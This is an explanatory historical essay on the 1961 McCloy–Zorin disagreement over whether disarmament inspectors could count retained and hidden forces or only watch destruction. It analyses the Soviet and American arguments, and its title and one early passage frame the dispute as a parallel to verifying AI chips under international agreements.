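# The 1961 McCloy–Zorin dispute over inspecting retained forces, and its counterpart in AI agreements

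## The 1961 talks and the sentence left out of the agreed principles

The McCloy–Zorin dispute was a disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union over what international inspectors could look at while countries disarmed. It is named after the two men who negotiated a joint statement of eight principles for disarmament talks, which their governments issued on 20 September 1961. The American draft had contained one more sentence, on verification, which means checking that states do what they have promised. Verification was to ensure both that "agreed limitations or reductions take place" and that "retained armed forces and armaments do not exceed agreed levels at any stage". The Soviet side accepted the rest of the draft but refused this sentence, and the Americans took it out.

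Both sides accepted that inspectors could watch a crew cut up a bomber, but they disagreed over whether inspectors could then count the bombers still on the airfields and look for undeclared ones. Without such inspections, a country could destroy weapons in front of witnesses and keep or build as many as it liked elsewhere. But allowing them meant letting foreigners examine the defences of a state that was still armed and still had enemies. Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence now raise much the same question about AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models. The question is whether it is enough to confirm that a country destroyed some of its chips, or whether somebody also has to account for the rest.

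### Terms, with a small example

Suppose a treaty requires a state to cut its arsenal to 70 missiles. That number is a ceiling, the most missiles the state may hold at that stage (the 1961 negotiators wrote "agreed levels"). The state first submits a declaration, its own statement of what it holds and where, which lists 100 missiles at five bases. Inspectors then watch a crew crush 30 of them. Those 30 are the reduction, the weapons the state gives up. Whatever it still has afterwards, declared or hidden, is its retained forces.

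Now suppose the state had 120 missiles all along and kept 20 in a tunnel. Those 20 are an undeclared stock, meaning weapons that exist but appear in no declaration.

| | According to the declaration | In fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missiles at the start | 100 | 120 |
| Reduction | 30 | 30 |
| Retained forces | 70 | 90 |
| Ceiling | 70 | 70 |

The inspectors in this story made no mistake. The 30 missiles were real, and all 100 entries in the declaration were accurate. But the declaration was incomplete, and the inspectors could have watched missiles being crushed for a year without discovering that. They also had no baseline, which is a verified stock at the start of an agreement from which to measure reductions, and had only a number supplied by the state.

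A missing baseline does more harm when a treaty sets its cuts as percentages, as the American plan of 1962 did. Under a 30 per cent cut, the state with the tunnel would destroy 30 of its 120 missiles instead of 36, because it declared only 100, and the inspectors would certify that it had complied. New production, like the tunnel, gives the state missiles that the inspectors don't count. If it built ten more after the inspectors left, it would have 100, as many as it originally declared.

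American officials knew that destruction was the easy part to verify. *Toward a World Without War* (1962), a booklet from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the United States had set up the year before, uses nuclear material as an example. Inspectors need only supervise the destruction or transfer of a specific quantity to verify a cut in a stockpile, but to verify a ban on production, they might have to locate and inspect all the plants and check for secret ones.

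### General and complete disarmament

The 1961 talks aimed at general and complete disarmament, which meant abolishing national armed forces in stages, except for those needed to keep internal order and to man a United Nations peace force. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, proposed a four-year programme for this to the UN General Assembly in September 1959, and the Assembly adopted the goal in resolution 1378 on 20 November. A committee of ten countries, five from each bloc, met in Geneva in 1960 to work on it. The Western delegations complained that the Soviet programme would let inspectors in only after disarmament was over, while the communist delegations complained that the West wanted control first and disarmament later. The Soviet Union also refused to let anyone verify the starting figures from which it was promising to cut, so the baseline was in dispute a year before the sentence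 omitted from the agreed principles. The communist delegations walked out on 27 June 1960.

John J. McCloy, a lawyer and banker who had run the World Bank and then the American administration in occupied Germany, became President Kennedy's adviser on disarmament in 1961. Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister and ambassador to the United Nations, had already argued the subject with Western delegations in 1957 and 1960. On 30 March 1961 the two governments announced an exchange of views on disarmament. That night McCloy spent two hours at the Polish mission in New York with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. Zorin was also present. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, McCloy told them that he had taken the job not to manoeuvre but to help bring about an agreement.

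In the week before the talks opened, McCloy particularly wanted Kennedy to approve the thesis that general and complete disarmament was achievable only in a world of law, according to Rostow's *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* to the president. The Soviets held that disarmament was the objective in itself.

### Washington, Moscow, New York

The first round ran in Washington from 19 to 30 June. McCloy first asked which countries should sit on a new negotiating committee, then circulated a draft of principles with two sentences on aims and one very long sentence on method. The draft's stated aim, as recorded in the State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19*, was "controlled universal disarmament". It required effective verification of all disarmament obligations "through the entire process" but had no separate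 clause on retained forces. Zorin wanted to discuss the disarmament programme before the committee.

Eleven sessions later the two sides were not much closer. Zorin objected that the Americans would not make general and complete disarmament the main task, commit themselves to a single treaty, or set a time limit for the whole programme. They accepted time limits for particular measures, and he asked why these could not be added up. The State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30* also records his suspicion that Washington meant to turn attention to isolated measures "which will involve control over armaments". That was eleven weeks before McCloy tabled the draft containing the disputed sentence, so Zorin did not improvise the Soviet objection in September.

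On that last day in Washington, McCloy said that the United States would enter wider negotiations with other countries whether or not the two sides had agreed on any principles. Zorin replied that it would be senseless to convene those negotiations without an agreed statement of the task.

The second round took place in Moscow from 17 to 29 July. The Soviet side brought a new draft of principles, which caught the Americans unprepared. Their embassy reported that the draft weakened the standing American complaint that Moscow was blocking progress by refusing to discuss principles. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode lists the options the embassy saw: offer a few amendments, propose a recess, or restate the differences and move straight to wider negotiations. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, chose amendments, though he thought agreement unlikely. McCloy was in a hurry to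 get home in any case. He had been to see Khrushchev, and ninety per cent of their conversation had been about Berlin. On 29 July he told Zorin that the United States wanted a recess.

By the time they met again in New York, on 6 September, East Germany had put up the Berlin Wall and the Soviet Union had broken a three-year pause in nuclear testing. The United States resumed its own tests, underground, on 15 September. Even so, the talks made progress. On 14 September, at the 22nd meeting by the numbering in the State Department's *September 1961* list of documents, McCloy presented a full American draft. On 18 September, at the 23rd, Zorin accepted all of it except one sentence. The 25th and last session was on 19 September.

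### The eight principles

The text that Zorin and Stevenson (1961), in *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations*, sent to the General Assembly fills about three pages. (Adlai Stevenson was the American ambassador to the United Nations.) In brief, the two governments agreed that:

1. The goal is a programme under which disarmament is general and complete, war no longer settles international problems, and reliable procedures for settling disputes peacefully come in alongside.
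2. States keep only the non-nuclear arms and forces they need for internal order, and they supply men for a United Nations peace force.
3. Everything else goes: armed forces, bases, arms production, weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them, military training, military budgets.
4. Disarmament proceeds in stages with time limits. The next stage begins after a review, and a decision that states have carried out the last stage's measures, that these have passed verification, and that any extra verification the next stage needs is ready.
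5. The measures are balanced, so that no state gains a military advantage at any point.
6. All of it happens under international control.
7. Institutions for keeping the peace grow stronger as disarmament advances.
8. Negotiators seek the widest agreement at the earliest date, and early partial measures may go ahead if they form part of the total programme.

Both sides had made concessions. The Americans had accepted general and complete disarmament by name, along with a time limit for each stage. The Soviets had dropped their demand that one stage follow another automatically and had accepted the peacekeeping language McCloy wanted. The eighth principle is a compromise on June's dispute over a single treaty.

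### Paragraph 6

The missing sentence was left out of the sixth principle, which ends with a promise that seems to give the Americans everything they could have asked for. Inspectors from a new International Disarmament Organization, with all parties as members, would have "unrestricted access without veto to all places", but only "as necessary for the purpose of effective verification". Two sentences earlier, the principle describes what was to be verified. There the governments had agreed that the nature and extent of control would depend on what it took to verify "the disarmament measures being carried out in each stage".

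In the missile example, if the measure is "destroy 30 missiles", the necessary places are those where the missiles are crushed, and inspectors have unrestricted access to them. If the measure is "hold no more than 70 missiles", the necessary places include every base, factory and tunnel that might contain a 71st. The words allow either reading. The opening of the paragraph leans towards the American one, since it calls for control strict enough to give "firm assurance that all parties are honouring their obligations", and a ceiling is an obligation if a treaty makes it one. The phrase about measures in each stage leans towards the Soviet one, as does the third principle, which lists things to disband, dismantle, eliminate and stop without mentioning interim levels. But that list also includes an end to arms production, which inspectors cannot verify by watching weapons being destroyed.

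The Americans had worked on the phrase that the Soviet side later used to support its narrow reading. In *Telegram 308 from Moscow, July 28*, Llewellyn Thompson (1961), the American ambassador there, asked Washington's view of two further amendments to the Soviet draft. One put the "firm assurance" language into paragraph 6. The next sentence, he wrote, would then tie the extent of control to "the disarmament measures carried out in each stage". He seems to have been adjusting a sentence already in the Soviet text, so the limit apparently did not originate with the Americans. They were content with it in July, but by September they evidently thought it needed an accompanying sentence about retained forces, which would have ruled out the narrow reading.

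Zorin addressed the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, on 15 November. In the summary record, the United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961), he endorsed control "without any veto or restrictions" by inspectors who could go wherever their duties required. He immediately added that this control would be over disarmament, not over the forces and weapons that states retained at any given stage. He evidently saw no conflict between the two statements, and there is none under the narrow reading, which the published wording of paragraph 6 allows.

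### Why the Americans let the sentence go

On the night of 18 September, with Zorin's offer pending, McCloy and Arthur Dean, the American negotiator at the nuclear test ban talks, cabled Washington with instructions that the message reach the president by eight the next morning. In the cable, *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, they advised "on balance" that the United States delete the sentence and record agreement on the rest.

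Most of their reasons were about how a refusal would look. The Soviet side had now accepted the whole American text except one sentence, and if Washington walked away it would seem to be looking for a pretext. It would also be contradicting itself, because McCloy had been saying since June that the United States would negotiate without any agreed principles, and it would now be refusing to negotiate when it had nearly all of them. Another reason was that agreement would end the Soviet "monopoly" on general and complete disarmament and give the idea "a distinctly American twist". In its instructions of 2 September, the State Department had similarly recommended the talks as good for America's "posture of reasonableness", but had warned against undue concessions while the Soviet Union was vulnerable to criticism over its nuclear tests.

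On the substance, they argued that the Soviet side was not asking the United States to change its position, that both sides could reserve the question for later, and that the remaining text was consistent with the American view. All of this was true, but the text was also consistent with the Soviet view, and the telegram does not address that. The two men said they would try for substitute wording, which they expected to stop short of explicitly affirming the American position on "clandestine activities". The published paragraph contains no substitute. The phrase "clandestine activities" suggests that, although the omitted sentence refers to levels, its drafters were worried about undeclared weapons, such as missiles hidden in a tunnel.

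They offered four safeguards, and the Americans carried out every one:

- The United States had already handed the Soviet side a memorandum stating its position in the strongest terms, and would file it with the United Nations. The memorandum, dated 14 September, went into UN document A/4880.
- McCloy would write to Zorin, restating the position and affirming that it had not changed.
- The coming American disarmament plan contained the same demand in its preamble. Washington released the plan on 25 September, five days after the joint statement, with a requirement that the control organisation be able to certify that retained forces did not exceed permitted levels.
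- American speakers would repeat the point in the UN debate. Stevenson did so on 15 November, minutes after Zorin had spoken, and told the committee that on verification the United States would remain inflexible.

McCloy and Dean also wanted officials to brief the press that this was "a fairly limited step" and that disarmament was not imminent. Rusk took a similar view when he telephoned McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, on the evening of 19 September. He said he was sure they could live with the proposal, but that it would need careful explaining because "it is not a disarmament agreement or plan" but a statement of principles that both sides would take into account in later negotiations.

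That caution was gone by October 1962, when the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was calling the principles "a world charter for all disarmament negotiations" whose significance could not be overestimated. Its summary of them quotes the promise of unrestricted access but does not mention the omitted sentence. McCloy and Dean had warned that people could portray the agreement as more meaningful than it was.

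### The letters of 20 September

In a letter to Zorin dated the same day as the joint statement, McCloy recalled that Zorin would accept the American draft if one clause were removed from paragraph 6. He quoted the clause in full, called it "a key element in the United States position", and agreed to remove it on the understanding that the position itself had not changed. Zorin replied the same day that his government supported effective control over disarmament but opposed control over armaments, which it regarded as disguised espionage. The American government's collection *Documents on Disarmament, 1961* prints both letters immediately after the principles they qualify. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists the joint statement as document A/4879 and the American letter separately as A/4880, so a delegate who picked up only the first would not have learned of the dispute from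 it.

Kennedy (1961) thanked McCloy on 6 October in *Letter of Commendation to John J. McCloy*, writing that the talks with Zorin had "cleared away many of the misunderstandings and misconceptions" around general disarmament. This was true in the sense that each government now knew precisely what the other would not accept. But the safeguards had worked for both sides. According to the United Nations record of the November debate, Zorin accused the Americans of trying to read into the principles a meaning that could only complicate matters, while Stevenson complained that the Soviet position appeared not to have changed.

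The General Assembly adopted the principles unanimously on 20 December 1961. Some secondary accounts give that date, or just "December", for the joint statement, which was issued three months earlier. The two governments had meanwhile settled their other dispute, over who should negotiate, by adding eight countries from outside the blocs to the old committee of ten. The enlarged committee first met in Geneva on 14 March 1962, with the eight principles as its guide and the question of retained forces unresolved.

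## The Soviet case for inspecting only what is destroyed

Khrushchev had explained the Soviet objection to McCloy in person eight weeks before Zorin put it in his letter. They met on 26 and 27 July 1961, just after Kennedy had given a speech announcing more money for arms and a call-up of reserves over Berlin. On the second day, Khrushchev called the speech an ultimatum and asked how anyone could talk about disarmament with a country that was arming. McCloy said he had not read it. *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (Usachev and Sukhodrev, 1961), the Soviet record of the meeting, includes a short statement by Khrushchev that contains most of the Soviet case.

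Khrushchev wanted inspection to keep pace with disarmament. In each of the three stages, inspectors would confirm that every state had done what it promised for that stage, but nobody could "poke his nose" into measures due in later stages. Once disarmament was complete, a permanent inspectorate would take over, with no limits and no veto, and its teams could go anywhere in either country. He reasoned that there would be no secrets left to protect by then, because "when there are no weapons and no armies there cannot be intelligence".

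He thought that inspectors who arrived before disarmament would be doing intelligence work, and that what they found might end disarmament altogether. The Americans would see the Soviet forces and perhaps conclude, in the English translation, "that you have less" than they had thought. Taken literally, this means that the Americans would find themselves behind and go home to build more. He may have meant the reverse, that they would find the Soviet Union weaker than they had feared and see no need to bargain. That reading fits the facts better. Zorin told the United Nations in November that everyone knew the Soviet Union was ahead in the means of delivering nuclear weapons, a claim that inspectors counting launch pads in 1961 would have tested. By 1964, *Soviet Influences on an Arms Control Environment*, a RAND Corporation paper (Wolfe, 1964), referred to the closure of the "so-called missile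 gap".

Khrushchev offered to let foreign inspectors work on Soviet soil during disarmament, at railway junctions, on main roads, and in ports and airfields. Soviet proposals had offered the same since 1955 to guard against surprise attack. But he would not let inspectors examine missiles or missile bases. He said he would let nobody near the launch pads as long as the United States kept bases on foreign territory, because missiles and nuclear weapons were now his country's main weapons.

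### "Control over disarmament", not "control over armaments"

In these documents "control" means checking, and the translator of the July conversation wrote "monitoring". Control over disarmament meant checking the weapons a state was giving up, the factories it was closing and the units it was disbanding, while control over armaments meant checking what it was keeping. *Arms Inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reduced the two positions to slogans. One side wanted "no more control than there is disarmament", and the other wanted no more disarmament than there was control.

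Zorin relied on this distinction in his letter of 20 September, which made the charge of disguised espionage. On the same day the Soviet government (1961) issued a long statement on the bilateral talks, which the Moscow journal *International Affairs* printed in English. Zorin explained the reasoning more fully at the United Nations on 15 November. He traced the American demand back to 1958, when, in his view, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and UN ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge had shown that the United States wanted "arms control" rather than an end to the arms race. This was an accusation because, as Wolfe explains, Soviet writers used "arms control" as a term of abuse for a Western scheme to make the arms race respectable and to spy under cover of inspection.

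An inspector with a treaty right to visit a missile base can legally gather much the same information as a spy who photographs it. The Soviet government had recent reason to take this seriously, having shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Sverdlovsk in May 1960. The next month, Khrushchev wrote to Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, that the West was interested only in controls that would supply espionage data to NATO, according to *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965).

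Zorin also complained that the American plan required too much inspection for too little disarmament. According to the United Nations record, he said that the only practical disarmament in its first stage was a cut to 2.1 million men on each side. In return, inspectors would examine all the remaining forces and weapons, along with the atomic industry and the means of delivering nuclear weapons. This description was unfair, and he admitted a moment later that the first stage also dealt with delivery vehicles. But he had a real difficulty to point to, because verifying a ceiling takes about the same amount of inspection whether the cut is large or small. If a state starts with 100 missiles, inspectors must search the same places to confirm that it has kept no more than 95 as they would to confirm that it has kept no more than 70. A state that gives up five missiles therefore exposes as much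 of its territory as one that gives up thirty, and gets much less disarmament from the other side in exchange.

### The draft treaty of March 1962

*The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986) reprints the draft treaty that the Soviet delegation submitted in Geneva on 15 March 1962. The general rule, in Article 2, was that each disarmament measure would come with "such control measures as are necessary for verification of that measure". This wording is as ambiguous as paragraph 6 of the agreed principles.

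Article 11 set a first-stage ceiling of 1.7 million servicemen and civilian employees for each of the two powers. To check it, inspectors would go to the places where units were disbanding and their equipment was being destroyed. The article did not provide for inspecting the barracks of the 1.7 million who remained. States would supply figures on their forces, but only those the current stage required, so there would be no full baseline at the start.

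| Stage | What states give up | What inspectors may see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, 15 months | All missiles, aircraft, ships and guns able to deliver nuclear weapons; all submarines; foreign bases; troops above 1.7 million | The destruction, the closing of factories, the disbanding of units, launches of peaceful rockets, budget records |
| Second, 15 months | Nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons; troops above one million | The destruction, and every plant that mines, makes or uses nuclear material |
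| Third, 12 months | All remaining forces, arms production and war ministries | The disbanding and destruction, with the documents on it |
| Afterwards | | Any point at any time, from the ground or the air |

The draft allowed inspection of more than what was destroyed. Factory closures were a check on future production, and financial inspectors reading the central budget records might notice spending on an army that was supposed to be shrinking. From the first day, warships had to stay in home waters and aircraft able to carry weapons of mass destruction had to stay in national airspace. The International Disarmament Organization would verify this, so it would check the movements of retained forces, though not their number. Andrei Gromyko told the Geneva committee on the day of the draft that his government wanted no loopholes for the secret production of weapons once disarmament had begun.

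Article 38 also accepted, once disarmament was complete, the inspection of retained forces that Zorin had refused in September. States would keep police contingents with light firearms, and inspectors would verify how many police there were, where they were and what weapons they had. So the Soviet Union did not object in principle to counting what a state kept, provided that it kept only police. The stages of disarmament were to take three and a half years in total, starting six months after the treaty came into force, so unrestricted access would have begun after four years. The Soviet declaration of September 1959, which launched the programme, had given the reason for this timing, which was that states would by then "have nothing to hide from each other".

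The Soviet Union also wanted a "troika", an executive with three heads representing the communist, Western and neutral states equally. But Khrushchev told McCloy that the troika was only for commanding international armed forces, and that inspection needed neither one nor a veto.

### Inspection as a target list

The Soviet case combines three separate arguments of unequal strength. The strongest, the one about targets, is a claim about military risk.

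The state with 70 missiles might face an enemy with 140 weapons, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying a missile at a known site. If an inspection has revealed all 70 sites, the enemy can aim two weapons at each. Each missile then has a 4 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of surviving, so about three of the 70 will be left to fire back. If the enemy knows only half the sites, the other 35 missiles survive however many weapons it uses on the ones it can find. These figures are only illustrative, but a state can deter an attack far more convincingly with 35 surviving missiles than with three.

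Reductions make the exposure worse until the last missile is gone, and then the danger disappears. When the state is down to 20 missiles, the enemy can aim seven weapons at each known site. This explains the odd sequence in the Soviet proposals, which called for narrow inspection for four years and then inspection of everything. It also explains why the Soviets could accept inspectors watching the destruction, since knowing the location of a demolished silo doesn't help an attacker.

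Both sides were planning such attacks. On 26 July, Khrushchev told McCloy that his General Staff had set aside several dozen bombs for Britain, and that in a war he would have to put out of action all the surrounding countries with American bases (*Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*, 1961). His planners could find those bases without much trouble, while the Americans were still looking for his missiles. Finkelstein agreed that Soviet strategic strength depended far more on secrecy than Western strength did. Zorin presumably had this in mind when he said that control over retained forces would favour "States with aggressive intentions", because a list of targets is most useful to the side that attacks first.

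The condition about foreign bases is weaker. In one speech, Khrushchev told McCloy that he would bar inspectors from his launch pads until the bases were gone, and that long-range missiles were making such bases less important. If so, closing them would have done little to protect the launch pads, because missiles in the United States could hit the same coordinates. The bases were a real grievance, but Khrushchev seems to have demanded their closure more as a concession in return for inspection than as protection for the launch pads.

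Secrecy also had a domestic purpose, since international inspection would have weakened the Communist Party's monopoly of power, as Wolfe observed.

### Paying before delivery

Khrushchev's complaint about monitoring without disarmament concerns the order of events, which affects both risk and bargaining. If a treaty collapses after the first inspections, both sides can rebuild the weapons they have destroyed, but neither can make the other forget where its launch pads are. A state might even sign a treaty planning to inspect and then find a reason to withdraw. The Soviet Union could also trade its secrecy for the closing of bases or for deep cuts, and it would have had less to offer once the inspectors had been everywhere.

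Khrushchev objected to inspection that came before disarmament, which was a good argument against a full inventory before the first cut. It was a weaker argument against the sentence McCloy removed, which allowed inspection and disarmament to proceed together. Inspectors could have checked retained forces at the end of the first stage, after both sides had already made some cuts.

Soviet negotiators once had another reason to doubt that wide inspection was worth the loss of secrecy. In May 1955 their government said that a country could organise secret production of nuclear weapons beyond the reach of any inspectors, so an agreement relying on inspection "would create a false sense of security". Clemens and Griffiths record that Nikolai Bulganin, then premier, said the next day that one could have controllers without having control. On this view, a country would hand over its secrets and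 its rival would still not trust it. But hidden production is just as much of a problem for a treaty under which inspectors see only what is destroyed.

From 1959 the Soviet answer was to offer everything at once. According to the State Department, Zorin told McCloy on 30 June 1961 that his government would accept any controls the Americans asked for if they accepted the Soviet programme. He repeated the offer in November, and said that Moscow had even been prepared to let the West draft the control arrangements. Clemens and Griffiths, who were working under contract to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, doubted that Moscow expected serious negotiations on its comprehensive plans of 1957 to 1962, and thought it had put them forward mainly as propaganda. Finkelstein suspected similar motives, but also thought that both governments might have chosen to quarrel over inspection because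 they were not ready to bargain over which weapons to give up. Whether the offer was sincere has no bearing on whether a list of missile sites is dangerous to the country that owns them.

### Little left to count

The remaining argument was that the Soviet programme would make the American demand unnecessary. Khrushchev told McCloy that bombs are easy to hide, so a partner could cheat. But if states destroyed everything that could carry a bomb, nobody would have a reason to keep one. "Bombs are not grenades," he said, "you don't throw them by hand." Under the 1962 draft, states would eliminate all carriers within fifteen months of the start. No missiles would then be allowed, and the only forces still uncounted would be soldiers with conventional weapons.

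The argument worked only if the destruction was complete, which was what the Americans wanted inspectors to confirm. It also depended on a programme that Washington and London had found unacceptable in June 1960, because losing their delivery vehicles and overseas bases in the first stage would have removed their main means of deterrence.

This argument was also a late addition to the Soviet case. The 1959 plan had left missiles and nuclear weapons to the third and last stage, so there would have been a great deal to count for most of the programme. Moscow moved the delivery vehicles to the first stage only in June 1960, after France had asked for them to go first. Both versions limited inspection in much the same way. In July 1961 Khrushchev told McCloy that he would agree to begin with ground weapons instead and leave the missiles for some time, if that suited the Americans, but he did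 not offer to let anyone count the missiles in the meantime.

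## The American case for counting what remains

In his letter to Zorin of 20 September 1961, McCloy explained why the United States had wanted the missing sentence. Whenever an agreement says that forces may not exceed a certain level at a certain point, he wrote, the inspectors must have all the rights and powers they need to make sure the limit is kept. He added that the United States considered this implicit in the agreed principles as a whole. Two days earlier, McCloy and Dean had told Washington that they were "not minimizing the importance" of the sentence they proposed to drop.

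The argument starts from what a state has promised, so one can accept it without believing that the Soviet Union meant to cheat. But it applies only where states have made promises about what they will keep, and the American plans contained many such promises.

### The plans of 1961 and 1962

The United States drafted the first plan during the summer of 1961, between McCloy's meetings with Zorin. McCloy (1961), in *Memorandum from McCloy to President Kennedy, August 11*, told the president that task forces from outside the government had worked on it first, then the interested departments, then Britain, Canada, Italy and France. France preferred not to put its name to any disarmament proposal at the time. The American government had not yet settled whether cuts in missiles and bombers had to be made together with cuts in troops and conventional weapons.

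The Defense Department insisted on that link and also wanted an early count. In *Letter from Gilpatric to McCloy, August 10*, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, accepted a first-stage ceiling of 2.1 million troops for each power. He thought the United States was at a substantial disadvantage in conventional forces, so he wanted the ceiling to mean small American cuts and large Soviet ones. He also wanted it to "require verification of actual force levels very early in the process". Otherwise, if the Soviet army was larger than Moscow admitted, it might still exceed 2.1 million after the reported cuts.

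Gilpatric wrote this five weeks before McCloy gave Zorin the draft with the disputed sentence, so that sentence may have come partly from the Pentagon. His letter also partly supports Zorin's complaint that the Americans wanted a great deal of inspection for very little disarmament, at least for American troops.

In *President Kennedy Addresses the United Nations*, Kennedy (1961) presented the plan on 25 September as a way to bring together those who insisted on a gradual approach and those who talked only of the final goal. He promised "balanced and safeguarded stages" that would give no state a military advantage. The State Department's *Freedom From War* (1961) set out the programme for the public. It proposed reducing missiles and bombers to "agreed levels" that negotiators would decide.

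The United States supplied more of the numbers on 18 April 1962, when its delegation in Geneva submitted the *Outline of Basic Provisions of a Treaty on General and Complete Disarmament*. William Foster, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told senators that September that his agency had been mainly responsible for the outline (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Arms Control and Disarmament*, 1962). It was still not a draft treaty, and the United States kept adjusting it. The United Nations' *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1962), from November, includes the outline with two amendments, one of them about how states would move from one stage to the next.

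In the three-year first stage, each side would cut its missiles, bombers and other major weapons by 30 per cent, in yearly steps of 10 per cent, and reduce its troops to 2.1 million. By the end of the second stage, each side would have 35 per cent of its original weapons left. According to Finkelstein, the Americans chose percentages because the two sides were starting from different levels, and equal percentage cuts would preserve the ratio between them. If one side had 1,000 missiles and the other 500, they would go down to 700 and 350. The United States would give up more nuclear strength, because it expected to have more, and the Soviet Union would give up more conventional weapons. The pace was meant to limit the damage from cheating. If one side failed to make its cuts in a given year, the other would be at a disadvantage of less than 10 per cent when it found out.

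The outline restored what McCloy had taken out of the principles. It called for verification that "agreed levels" of arms and forces "were not exceeded" and that nobody was secretly conducting activities the treaty limited or banned. The second requirement covered the "clandestine activities" that McCloy and Dean had raised as a worry in their telegram.

### Dean's rule and four kinds of promise

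Arthur Dean, by then the chief American delegate in Geneva, stated the American position as a general rule on the day his delegation submitted the outline. He said it was "the nature of the obligation that determines the type of control" needed. Finkelstein thought this a useful standard because a government could also use it to judge when it was asking for too much inspection. Some promises need no inspection beyond watching a state carry them out.

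The Soviet formula of control over disarmament is most clearly right for a promise to destroy a fixed number of weapons. If a state promises to scrap 300 tanks, inspectors can verify this by counting the wrecks, however many tanks the state keeps in other depots. Finkelstein attached one condition, that the reduction be irreversible. Cutting up a warship for scrap meets this condition, but disbanding a division hardly does, because the state can call the men up again. Gilpatric had made the same distinction in his letter, describing cuts in delivery vehicles as irreversible for practical purposes and cuts in conventional forces as quickly reversible.

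To verify a percentage cut, inspectors need a baseline as well as a count of what is left, because a state that hides part of its stock will also destroy too little.

A ceiling is less demanding in one way, because only the final number matters. Inspectors would still have to count everything at the end of a stage, but if they could do that, they would not need a baseline.

A promise to stop making a weapon may involve no destruction, and inspectors have to look for secret factories as well as check known ones. For missiles and bombers, Finkelstein suggests that inspectors visit every plant able to build them, go through the stock records for critical parts and large machine tools, keep track of people with experience of the work, and watch for test flights. Gilpatric was especially concerned about the material for nuclear weapons, because the American lead in it could disappear fairly quickly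 if the United States stopped production and the Soviet Union continued.

| Promise | Is watching the destruction enough? | What else inspectors must find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destroy 300 missiles | Yes, if the state cannot undo it | Nothing |
| Cut missiles by 30 per cent | No | The total at the start and the total left |
| Keep no more than 700 missiles | No | The total left |
| Stop making missiles | No | What the known factories are doing, and whether there are secret ones |

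Finkelstein found it hard to see how anyone could reasonably disagree with this, and complained that the Soviet Union seemed to deny "simple and unavoidable logic". Zorin could answer that his government had chosen commitments that the inspectors in its plan could check. It proposed to destroy all missiles and bombers within fifteen months, so there would be no ceiling on them to verify.

That answer works in principle for missiles, but the Soviet programme also contained the other kinds of promise. It provided for closing arms factories and capped troops at 1.7 million, a ceiling that had risen to 1.9 million by the time Finkelstein described it in November 1962. By then the programme also included a 30 per cent cut in conventional weapons. Under the Soviet draft, inspectors would have checked the troop ceiling by watching units disband, which is the kind of reduction a state can most easily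 reverse. So for soldiers and conventional weapons, Dean's rule counts against the Soviet treaty, whatever one thinks of the American plan.

### The arithmetic of the remainder

What a state has left after a reduction is

**actual remainder = declared − destroyed + undeclared**

The third term covers any weapons the state was hiding when it signed and any it built in secret afterwards. Inspectors at the scrapyard can measure the second term exactly, but the state supplied the figure for the first, and the inspectors know nothing about the third.

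Suppose a state declares 1,000 missiles, hides another 200 and destroys 300 under observation. Its declared stock falls to 700, which is its ceiling, but it still has 1,000 − 300 + 200 = 900 missiles.

The inspectors might go further, visit every declared base and count 700 missiles there. They would then know that the declaration was accurate about the weapons it listed, but not whether it was complete. McCloy's phrase "retained armed forces and armaments" covered both tasks, but they are very different in practice. To count the declared missiles, inspectors need access to a list of the addresses an enemy would most like to have. Looking for undeclared missiles requires some right to search places where there are supposed to be none, which could be almost anywhere.

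Counting declared weapons matters as well as searching for hidden ones, because a state could have a reason to exaggerate how many it has. If a treaty set each state's ceiling at 70 per cent of what it declared, a state with 1,000 missiles could declare 1,500, receive a ceiling of 1,050 and keep every missile it had. Counting the declared missiles would expose the exaggeration at once.

The same 200 hidden missiles become more important as the ceiling comes down:

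| Ceiling | Missiles destroyed under observation | Actual remainder | Hidden missiles as a share of the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 700 | 300 | 900 | 29% |
| 350 | 650 | 550 | 57% |
| 100 | 900 | 300 | 200% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | There is no permitted force |

The ceilings of 700 and 350 correspond to the ends of the first two stages of the American plan. At a ceiling of 700, a state that cheated would have about nine missiles for every seven on the other side, assuming that both had the same ceiling and the other was honest. At 100, the hidden missiles alone would be twice the permitted force, and the cheating state would have three missiles for every one on the other side. It could gain this advantage without building anything, by keeping its hidden missiles while both sides destroyed declared ones.

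### Would abolition solve the problem?

The bottom row of the table shows the outcome the Soviet programme aimed for. Khrushchev had told McCloy that if states destroyed every missile and bomber, there would be little left to count, and he was right that a total ban makes part of the inspectors' work easier. An inspector who finds a missile under a ceiling of 700 has to establish whether it is one of the permitted 700, whereas under a total ban any missile proves a violation. Finkelstein also thought that total prohibitions would be easier to inspect than partial ones in most circumstances.

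But abolition does not shorten the search. When a state has destroyed everything it declared, the first two terms of the formula cancel, and the actual remainder is the undeclared stock. Inspectors would still have to search the same forests and tunnels, and the other side would have no permitted missiles to offset any they missed. According to the preface to Finkelstein's study, an inspection able to rule out hidden stockpiles would intrude on a state's sovereignty at almost every point, which seemed unthinkable in 1962. Even a total ban on missiles needs a definition, because it might or might not cover missile parts, research, or crew training.

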